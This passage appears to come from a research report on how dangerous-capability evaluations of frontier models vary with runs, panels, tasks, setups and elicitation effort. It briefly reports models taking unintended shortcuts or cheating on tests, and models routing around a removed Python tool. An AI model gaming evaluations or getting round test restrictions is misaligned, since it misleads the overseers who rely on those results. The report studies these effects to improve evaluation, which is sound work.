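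Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By November 2025, further analysis had convinced the company that the model was below the threshold. The company had also revised its framework by then, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the warning level that the older model had reached. A loss of ability is unlikely to explain this, because Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on a set of laboratory biology questions. Revising a framework can change a verdict more than variation in scores does.

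### When a flipped score leaves the verdict alone

The flip formula assumes that a single score decides the verdict, but developers rarely rely on just one. Much of the arithmetic in the 20-task example may therefore have little bearing on real decisions, and several of these cases support this view.

Sonnet 4's 8 successes in 29 attempts at the data task could easily have been luck. A model with a true success rate exactly at the 20% cutoff would do at least that well about 21% of the time. But a result below the cutoff would not have mattered, because Opus 4 also crossed it, with 15 successes in 46 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to rule anything out. It judged both models to be below its research threshold based on harder tests. In one of those, which involved training a simulated four-legged robot, a single Opus 4 run scored 1.25 against a cutoff of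 1, but most runs scored far lower and Anthropic's judgment did not change.

Gemini 3 Pro is an even clearer example. It solved 11 of the first 12 challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Experts counted those two because they thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way, but the verdict would have been the same with nine. The model also solved none of the company's 13 harder challenges, which simulate complete attacks. In deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, these preliminary results outweighed any score it could have gotten on the first 12.

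The verdict then depends heavily on those 13 failures. If Google DeepMind made only ten attempts at a challenge, the model's true success rate on it could be as high as 26%. With 200 attempts, the limit falls to 1.5%. The 13 challenges may also not represent other attacks well. Even if they were a random sample, the model might still be able to complete up to 21% of attacks of that kind. A second test can absorb the variation in the first, but it adds some uncertainty of its own.

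For Claude Opus 4, the verdict probably did not depend on any single test. Even with a lower ratio in the planning trial, evaluators would still have had the high virology score and a report from outside experts who saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. A formal rule could have produced either verdict. A rule that flagged a model for passing any one test would have flagged Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and even the older Sonnet 3.7, because all three beat the human experts on a set of virology questions. A rule that flagged only models that passed every test would have cleared Opus 4, which outperformed experts on 17 of 33 weapons knowledge questions and needed 27 to pass.

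The objection is therefore right that one flipped score often doesn't change the verdict. It is weaker when most scores are near their cutoffs, because then no clear result can outweigh a doubtful one. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, both above the 0.5 cutoff, so neither score ruled the capability out. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, partly because of the planning trial and the outside experts' assessment. A different trial result might have changed that verdict.

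### Whether judgement removes variation or hides it

Unlike a formula, experts can read transcripts, notice that a model cheated, or suspect that a setup has failed. For example, when Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 on one set of research tasks, Anthropic suggested that this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

But experts' judgements vary too. Anthropic called its weapons knowledge test "highly variable" because people graded the answers. Google DeepMind reported that the 15 experts who examined Gemini 2.5 Deep Think differed in their estimates of how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model. The arithmetic for test runs also applies to panels. If a borderline case would convince half of all equally qualified panels, two panels picked at random would disagree half the time, even if they saw identical scores.

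A company normally convenes a panel only once, so nobody sees this variation. The samples can also be very small. For Opus 4, Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior researcher, and planned to rule this out only if fewer than half said yes. None of the four said yes, but if half of all the company's researchers would have, four picked at random would all have said no about 6% of the time.

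Judgement can also change a verdict when scores barely move. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, though OpenAI treated only the agent as High in biology. The change may have been justified, since an agent with a browser and a terminal could be more useful to an attacker, but a reader could not have predicted it from the scores.

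Selective checking is a subtler problem, because evaluators naturally look for errors behind a worrying score but may give a reassuring one less attention. Suppose the evaluator in the 20-task example repeats the test only after a run crosses the cutoff, and flags the model only if the second run crosses too. False alarms for the weaker model fall from 17% to 3%, but the chance of missing the stronger model rises from 17% to 31%. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 carried a similar risk, since following up with only the five people who gave worrying answers could lower the count but not raise it.

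The published verdict may also express less uncertainty than the judgement behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" the High level, while the company announced the same day that it lacked definitive evidence of this. Both statements lead to the same safeguards. But someone comparing OpenAI's verdict with another evaluator's would need to know whether OpenAI meant that the model had reached the level or only that it could not rule this out, because "not ruled out" and "below, in our best estimate" can both be reasonable readings of the same score.

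*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments in twelve developers' frameworks make company decisions hard to predict. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing the tests, so that experts can later reach consensus on whether a result exceeds them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes something close to this, with each capability threshold corresponding to a measurable score. A company that prefers to keep its discretion could still measure how much its judgement varies by giving the same results to two panels that do not confer and publishing both verdicts.

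## How much disagreement comes from setups and how much from tasks

Two panels with the same standards can reach opposite verdicts if they see different scores. A developer usually tests a model with its own tasks and setup, and a government institute may use different ones. If the developer reports a score of 62 and the institute reports 40, the 22-point gap could have several causes at once.

### The parts of a gap

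An evaluator's score can be written as a sum:

score = m + T + S + I + R

Here m is the model's average over all the tasks and setups that evaluators might choose. T is the task effect, which is positive if the evaluator's tasks are easier for the model than most. S is the setup effect, which is positive if the model performs better with the evaluator's setup than with most others. I is the interaction between tasks and setup. For example, a small token budget lowers a model's score more on long tasks than on short ones. R is the effect of chance on a particular run.

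Suppose two evaluators choose their tasks and setups independently, and each averages n runs. The variance of the gap between their scores is

variance of the gap = 2(σ_T² + σ_S² + σ_I² + σ_R²/n)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of T, and so on. The factor of 2 reflects the fact that both evaluators' scores vary. If they use the same tasks, T cancels and σ_T² drops out. If they use the same setup, σ_S² drops out. The interaction disappears only if they share both.

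The table shows the typical size of the gap when the standard deviations are 5 points for tasks, 4 for setups, 3 for the interaction and 1.5 for a single run.

| What the evaluators share | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 points |
| Setup | 8.5 points |
| Tasks | 7.4 points |
| Tasks and setup | 2.1 points |

Tasks are the largest source of variation in this example, yet sharing them shrinks the typical gap by only 28%.

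### Two evaluators exchange tasks

To find out which part of the gap between the scores of 62 and 40 is largest, each evaluator has to run the other's tasks. In the following invented example, both use a cutoff of 50 and average enough runs to make random variation negligible.

| | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A's setup | 62 | 58 |
| Evaluator B's setup | 44 | 40 |

Replacing A's setup with B's lowers the score by 18 points on either task set, and replacing A's tasks with B's lowers it by 4 points with either setup. The difference in setup therefore accounts for 18 of the 22 points, or 82%. The interaction is zero (62 − 58 − 44 + 40 = 0). The model scores above 50 on both task sets with A's setup and below 50 on both with B's. Swapping tasks therefore changes neither verdict, so the evaluators should work on their setups if they want to agree.

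Now suppose that B had scored 52 on A's tasks instead of 44. The original gap is still 22 points, but the explanation depends on the order of the comparison:

- Starting from A's score and changing the setup first, the score goes from 62 to 52 to 40. Setup explains 10 points and tasks explain 12.
- Changing the tasks first, it goes from 62 to 58 to 40. Tasks explain 4 points and setup explains 18.

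Both calculations are correct. They differ because the setup matters more on one task set than on the other, so there is no single "share due to setup". An analyst could average them and attribute 14 points to setup, but that is only a convention. A token cap could easily produce this pattern. If A's tasks are short and B's are long, B's smaller token budget might lower scores by 10 points on A's tasks and 18 on B's.

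B would reverse its verdict if it adopted either A's tasks, which would give 52, or A's setup, which would give 58. A would reverse its verdict only if it adopted both B's tasks and B's setup. B could therefore reasonably blame either its tasks or its setup for the disagreement, while A could reasonably say that neither alone is enough to explain it.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a simple difference, because it combines the noise of four scores. Detecting an interaction of d points with 80% reliability takes about 32s²/d² runs of each combination, where s is the standard deviation between runs. The 8-point interaction here therefore takes two runs of each combination when s is 1.5 points, and about 31 when s is 7.9, as in the earlier 20-task example.

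### Effect sizes in doublings

Ten points on an easy test may mean something quite different from ten points on a hard one. Time horizons offer a more comparable scale. METR estimates a model's chance of success on a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β at 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If a change in the test multiplies the horizon by a factor f, it moves the horizon by log₂ f doublings.

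The table compares estimates from METR and AISI. For the sampling of tasks, it gives 95% intervals.

| What changes | Horizon | Multiplies it by | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: sample of tasks, typical model | 50% | 0.5 to 2 | −1 to +1 |
| METR: sample of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 0.4 to 4.2 | −1.4 to +2.1 |
| METR: public tasks left out, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| METR: another reasonable curve, recent models | 50% | As little as 0.65 | As low as −0.6 |
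| METR: correction for errors in task lengths, leading models | 50% | About 0.7, possibly 0.4 to 1 | About −0.5, possibly −1.3 to 0 |
| METR: four times the tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | About 1 | About 0 |
| AISI: 20 times the tokens, one recent model | 80% | 6 | +2.6 |
| AISI: 20 times the tokens, most capable models | 80% | 7 | +2.8 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is much wider. According to METR, one of the main researchers behind the method wrote in January that he had no idea whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The suite has too few long tasks to show where the strongest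 models start to fail.

The bootstrap also resamples attempts, so these intervals include run-to-run variance, but it probably adds little to their width. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the variance in success rates between tasks is 1/6, and the run-to-run variance of a single attempt averages 1/12. METR makes six attempts per task, and averaging them reduces the run-to-run variance to 1/72. It then accounts for about 8% of the variance in the average score on such tasks, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

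Removing a small share of the tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially, even when the setup stays the same. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of its roughly 230, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The model would have crossed an eight-hour threshold with those tasks but not without them. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

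The choice of curve matters because a time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve falls to a given success rate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon.

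Task lengths are also uncertain because METR often has to estimate how long a task takes people, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are especially likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of models that can solve them.

### What the doublings can't show

The table does not prove that setups matter more than tasks, even though its largest numbers are for token budgets. The intervals show how far an estimate might move if METR drew another sample of similar tasks, while the token figures show the effect of one deliberate and very large change. If two evaluators each built a suite like METR's, their horizons would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5, and by a factor of more than 2.7 only 5% of the time. A 20-fold difference in budget on AISI's hacking challenges would have a much larger effect, but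 a twofold difference might not.

The suites also cover different work. METR's contains software, machine learning and some cybersecurity tasks, while AISI's consists of hacking challenges. AISI reports 80% horizons, and the same change can affect 80% and 50% horizons differently. AISI also fits its curves with a penalty on steep slopes. METR removed a similar penalty in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

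In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared scaffolds and also checked the effect of giving a model four times the tokens. The time horizon showed almost no change. If it had grown as fast with the budget as it did in AISI's tests, it would have been about 2.4 times as long. One possible reason for the difference is that METR started from 8 million tokens and AISI from 2.5 million, so METR's model may already have had most of the tokens it could use. The tasks and the models also differed. In the runs with Claude Code and Codex, METR also told the models how many tokens they had left, which may have helped them use the budget well.

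The sampling interval can also understate how much tasks matter, because it covers only tasks of the same general kind. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Evaluators who choose different kinds of tasks could therefore disagree far more than evaluators who choose different token budgets from the table.

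### When institutes test the same model

Tests by several institutes on the same tasks should give better evidence of how much setups matter, because differences between tasks can't contribute to the gap in results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, ran a pilot in which its US, UK and Singapore members all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

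On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teams' scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and to limits on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The model would still have passed a 95% cutoff in the US and Singapore tests but not in the UK's.

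The pilot also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Here the institutes deliberately used different prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, with reasoning before the answer | 82.7 |

The US team had also spent extra time optimising its prompt. With a cutoff of 75, the UK's verdict would have differed from the other two, and with a cutoff of 80, the US's would have. The reported margins of error were 0.4 points or less, so chance explains little of the 9.4-point range. Because all three teams used the same questions, the setups must explain nearly all of it. However, one shared task set cannot separate S from I, so the same prompts might produce a larger or smaller gap on other questions.

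In July 2025, the network ran an exercise closer to a dangerous capability test. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking challenges. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The baseline setup gave the models 10 attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python code. The testers then changed one part of the setup at a time.

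The choice of task set had by far the largest effect. The table shows Model E's average success rate with three prompts.

| Task set | Baseline prompt | Added reasoning instructions | Step-by-step reasoning with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode, 79 tasks | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Cybench, 40 tasks | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The variance split attributes more than 99% of the variance in these six averages to the task set. With a cutoff of 50%, changing the task set would reverse the verdict, but changing the prompt would not. The same is true of Model F.

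This result overstates how much the choice of tasks affects real verdicts. Cybench is much harder than Intercode, so a sensible evaluator would use a lower cutoff for it. For example, setting each cutoff by how well human experts do on the tasks would correct for much of the difference in difficulty. The remaining difference would come from one task set being unusually easy or hard for this model compared with people. Evaluators usually don't adjust the cutoff in the same way for a poor prompt or a small budget.

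The changes to the setup were also mild. The institutes removed the Python tool, but Python itself remained on the machine, and the models soon began running it from the command line. With this workaround, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode as before, but its success rate fell only slightly. Removing Python from the machine would have been a better test of whether tools matter.

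Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly changed Model F's scores. An evaluator who tested only Model F might have concluded that temperature didn't matter.

Some failures were hard to assign to either tasks or setup. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues report that this flaw in the task directly caused four failures in one set of ten attempts. Other tasks required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, even though a person could download it in a browser. A different evaluator's machine might have had access, which would have made the same task easier. An automated scan flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks. The scan made mistakes, but part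 of what looked like task difficulty may have come from the setup.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government institutes, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on any of 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

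The institutes published one joint set of results, so we can't tell from it how much they would have disagreed if they had tested separately. They could have disagreed on The Last Ones by chance alone. If Kimi K3's true success rate was 10% and each institute had made ten attempts of its own, there would have been a 45% chance that only one of them saw the model succeed.

Test conditions also differed between Kimi K3 and the US models. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. None of this is likely to explain a gap as large as 0 flaws against 20.

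### Different versions under one name

The variance split assumes that both evaluators test the same model, which is not always true. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that their results come from the newer one, which completed The Last Ones on twice as many attempts as the older one. METR lists its result under "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". A reader comparing two evaluators' results for "Claude Mythos Preview" could mistake a difference between versions for a difference in setup.

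Hosting can create a similar problem for open-weight models, because two evaluators could download identical weights and still run slightly different models. The report on the 2024 pilot lists the choice of cloud service and quantization as possible causes of different scores. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory but can change its answers.

### METR's view and AISI's

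In its March analysis, METR argues that the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI conclude that "benchmark scores are protocol-dependent", where the protocol includes the token budget, the number of submissions and the feedback a model receives. Each group mostly varied what the other held fixed, so these positions do not necessarily conflict.

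METR compared the effect of its task sample with the effect of analysis choices, such as the shape of the curve, but did not include setups in the comparison. It also doesn't resample scaffolds or budgets in its bootstrap. Before calculating a horizon, METR tries to remove setup problems by choosing a scaffold for each model on a separate set of practice tasks, fixing spurious failures, and checking whether the model had enough tokens. If this works, the remaining uncertainty should come mainly from the tasks. An evaluator that does less of this work can't assume the same of its own scores.

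AISI's experiments varied the token budget and kept the tasks fixed. They show clearly that the budget can matter a great deal, but not how much the estimates would change with other challenges. That change could be large, because only six of AISI's challenges take a person eight hours or more. The gain from larger budgets also differed widely between McFadyen and colleagues' task sets. The size of the setup effect therefore depends on the tasks, and this interaction alone supports neither position.

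The balance between setups and tasks has probably also changed over time. In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was often repeating itself, and more tokens did not help. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned that more capable models might respond differently, and newer ones have. The AI Security Institute reports that extra budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until about November 2025, but that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Evidence from older models that setups hardly matter may therefore be out of date.

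The uncertainty from tasks has also grown. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current suite. Its comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than its estimates for each model, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But a threshold verdict depends on comparing a single model with a fixed cutoff, so that added precision does not help.

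### What nobody has measured

No two evaluators appear to have published results from running each other's dangerous capability tasks on the same version of a model, each with its own usual setup. The network's pilot had shared tasks and different setups, but it tested school mathematics, reading and languages. The 2025 exercise varied both tasks and setups on hacking challenges, but the institutes agreed on a baseline and changed one setting at a time, so it could not show what happens when evaluators differ in scaffold, prompt and budget at once. For instance, a small budget might lower scores much more with a wasteful scaffold than with an efficient one.

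The available figures also can't be used to estimate σ_S, which measures how much setups vary among evaluators in practice. An experiment can show that increasing the budget 20-fold multiplies the time horizon by seven, but the effect on real disagreements depends on how often two evaluators' budgets differ that much. That is hard to find out because published results often omit the budget.

A full exchange would be difficult even for willing evaluators. Institutes keep many of their hardest tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, and some biological tasks could be dangerous to share. A developer therefore can't run an institute's private tests, even though the institute can often run the developer's public ones. In the second version of the invented example, the evaluators would have the scores of 62, 52 and 40 but not the 58. They would conclude that setup explained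 10 of the 22 points, and would not discover that the difference in setup accounted for 18 points on the institute's own tasks.

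## A common setup or each evaluator's best effort

Evaluators who want comparable verdicts can all test a model in the same way, or each can try to get the best performance out of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the joint exercises, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that every model be scored by the same rules. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison of models may need identical settings, while a test of a model's best performance needs settings that suit that model.

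### What a common setup gains and loses

A common setup removes one source of disagreement, but in the earlier invented example, sharing only the setup cut the typical gap between two evaluators' scores by just 17%. A common setup also saves work, because evaluators can reuse the same software for every model.

But evaluators who agree can all be wrong. If every evaluator used a limit of 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, they would all conclude that no model could complete it, even though some models complete it with larger budgets.

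A common setup can also favour some models. Of METR's scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Suppose a test has a cutoff of 50. Model X scores 55 with ReAct and 47 with Triframe, while model Y scores 46 with ReAct and 54 with Triframe. Evaluators who all used the same scaffold would agree that only one model reaches the cutoff, X with ReAct or Y with Triframe. Testing each model with both scaffolds would show that X and Y can each reach it.

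If regulators chose one scaffold for everyone, developers could also train their models to work well in it. Scores in that scaffold would then rise faster than scores in others.

The loss may be small if the common scaffold is good. Before its comparison with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR tried Claude Code with two older Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds in any of these experiments.

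### Best effort and when to stop

If every evaluator got the most out of a model, their scores would be close to the model's limit and would no longer differ because of their setups. In practice, some evaluators have more skill, money or time than others, so a score partly reflects who did the testing. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". A developer may also be tempted to stop improving its setup early, since a higher score on a dangerous capability test could oblige it to add safeguards.

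No test can show that elicitation is complete, because after a failure there is always another prompt or tool to try.

An evaluator might stop once several changes in a row bring no improvement. The calculation for failed attempts applies here too: if ten changes chosen at random all fail to help, up to 26% of the remaining possibilities might help, at 95% confidence. But evaluators try the changes that occur to them rather than a random sample, and the changes that would work may be ones they never think of.

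Small improvements are also hard to detect. If A, the average randomness of a model's results on each task, is 0.1, the standard deviation between runs on 71 tasks is 3.8 points. An evaluator who runs the tasks once after each change could easily discard five changes that each add two points, and so miss a total gain of ten points.

Two teams working separately could estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds six useful changes and the other finds five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's changes, which suggests that it found about half of all the useful changes. There would then be about ten in total, of which the two teams together have found eight. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams think alike, as people in the same field often do.

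AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. A score that is still rising at the end of a test is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A score that has levelled off is better evidence, but it shows only that more tokens don't help with that scaffold and prompt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the original study of The Last Ones, tested seven models on two simulated attacks and found that scores had not levelled off as budgets grew.

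METR's comparison of scaffolds shows how an evaluator may stop looking for a better setup. A METR researcher read transcripts from tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, corrected the scoring errors, and checked whether a larger token budget helped. The researcher still thought that minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve performance moderately, but METR's cautious conclusion did not depend on having found the best scaffold.

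A best-effort evaluation also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% of the set for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final score, which about doubles the standard error compared with using all 40. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large task set can use a smaller share for tuning.

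### Matching a realistic attacker

Since nobody can prove that elicitation is complete, evaluators could instead aim to elicit as much capability as a realistic attacker would. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes this approach for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers that sign the code must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. They must also test the model under the conditions in which they expect customers to use it, for example with similar tools.

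This standard gives evaluators a reason to continue until they have done as much as an attacker could, and then to stop. It also helps explain some disagreements. If one evaluator assumes a novice with $100 and another assumes a well-funded criminal group, they can reach different verdicts without either having made a mistake.

Estimating what a particular attacker could do is much harder. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. The code does not specify any of these for evaluations. Its separate rules on protecting models from theft do describe one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

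An evaluator who used that description for hacking tests would have to match a large effort. Ten attackers working for three months would put in about 130 person-weeks. They would spend much of that time on the attack itself, but even a tenth of it spent tuning the model would be 13 person-weeks. In its first paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of the models it tuned most. If the attackers also spent a tenth of their money on attempts at $10 each, they could make roughly 10,000 attempts. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed for them, but an evaluator who made five attempts would have only a 0.5% chance of seeing it succeed.

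Attackers also don't need to be good at elicitation, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold that thousands of others use. An evaluator who tests only scaffolds a novice could build may therefore underestimate what a novice could do with a downloaded one. In other cases, a novice gets less out of a model than an evaluator does, for example because the novice can't tell which of several laboratory protocols is correct.

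The standard also changes over time. AISI expects larger budgets to become more accessible as the cost per token falls, and people may invent better scaffolds after a model's release. A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, so the relevant attacker may be someone working several years later with tools that don't exist yet.

An evaluator can also justify putting less effort into elicitation by assuming a weak attacker, as Meta did when it left retraining out of its tests. One check would be to see whether outside testers with the assumed attacker's skills, time and money elicit more capability from the model than the evaluator did.

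### Combining the two

Evaluators don't have to choose only one approach. Each could run a shared set of tasks twice, once with a common setup and budget and once with its own best setup, and publish both scores. In this invented example, the cutoff is 50:

| | Common setup | Own best setup |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 45 | 62 |
| Evaluator B | 46 | 48 |

The scores with the common setup are almost equal, so the two evaluators are probably testing the same model and scoring it the same way. Their best-effort scores differ because A's elicitation added 17 points and B's added only two. A's result should count for more, because B's lower score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. This doesn't hold if A tuned its scaffold on the test tasks, overlooked cheating, or spent more than any plausible attacker would.

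Taking the higher of two scores also introduces some upward bias from random variation. If the evaluators had equally good setups, each averaged nine runs, and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher score would be too high by only about 0.3 points on average.

Evaluators who report capability curves don't need to agree on a single budget. If one stops at 10 million tokens and another at 50 million, they can compare their scores at 10 million, and readers can see how much the larger budget added.

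Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis before testing, and report any departures from the plan. Regulators in most countries already require this for clinical trials, where companies had often hidden evidence that drugs didn't work or had side effects. An evaluator that had registered pass@5 could not quietly switch to pass@1 after seeing the model cross the cutoff.

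Elicitation is hard to specify in such a plan because nobody knows beforehand which prompt or scaffold will work best. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to revise their plans as long as they document the changes. An evaluator could also leave the prompt unspecified and register the tuning budget, practice tasks, scoring rule and stopping conditions.

Drug trials are registered mostly to prevent false claims that a treatment works, whereas the main danger in evaluating dangerous capabilities is wrongly reporting that a model can't do something. A plan should therefore set a minimum amount of elicitation and leave the evaluator free to do more. This would also answer part of Anthropic's 2024 objection that tests specified in advance could overlook emerging risks.

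Full reporting would help even where evaluators have agreed on nothing beforehand. The table lists what they could publish and is based partly on the network's record-keeping guidance.

| What evaluators publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Attempts and successes for each task | Whether chance or a different k could explain a gap |
| Scores at each token budget | Whether a different budget could explain it |
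| Prompts, scaffold, tools and scoring rule | How else the setups differ |
| Settings they tried and dropped | How much of the best score may be luck |
| Model version, hosting service and safeguards | Whether both evaluators tested the same model |

Evaluators may have good reasons to keep dangerous tasks and transcripts private. They could still publish the number of runs, k, the type of scaffold and the budget, since these details would rarely help an attacker.

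### What official documents require

None of the main official texts in the EU and the US sets a minimum number of runs.

| Document | Status | Elicitation | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet duties under the AI Act | At least state of the art; at least matches likely attackers and expected use | Enough computing for re-runs, but no number |
| NIST AI 800-2, January 2026 draft | Voluntary guidance | Covers "performance optimization", its term for elicitation | Number of attempts is a setting for evaluators to choose |
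| US executive order of June 2026 | Sets up voluntary testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU code is the most demanding. It defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so its requirements should rise as methods improve. The full text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also calls for giving evaluation teams enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Matching 130 person-weeks of work in 20 business days would take more than 30 people.

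The code is less specific about repetition. It requires results to be valid and reproducible, and mentions running a test several times under different conditions as one way to demonstrate validity. Developers must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations on request, but any summary they publish needs only a high-level description of the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation requirement with what eight developers report. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests related to weapons. Such details show that a developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities, but not whether an attacker could elicit more.

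Chance could affect which developers have to arrange independent testing. The code exempts a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. If two equally capable models each took five benchmarks once, and no margin were allowed, the new model would meet this condition only about once in 32 comparisons. The code also calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, which would make the exemption even harder to get. More runs would reduce that error, so a developer could justify a smaller safety margin.

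In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft of AI 800-2 as preliminary, voluntary guidance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes the draft for treating the number of attempts mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task in their own work. They tested 14 models and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. If that continues, repeated runs will still be needed as models become more accurate.

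NIST's later work does not point towards a common setup either. According to ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026), an August draft helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

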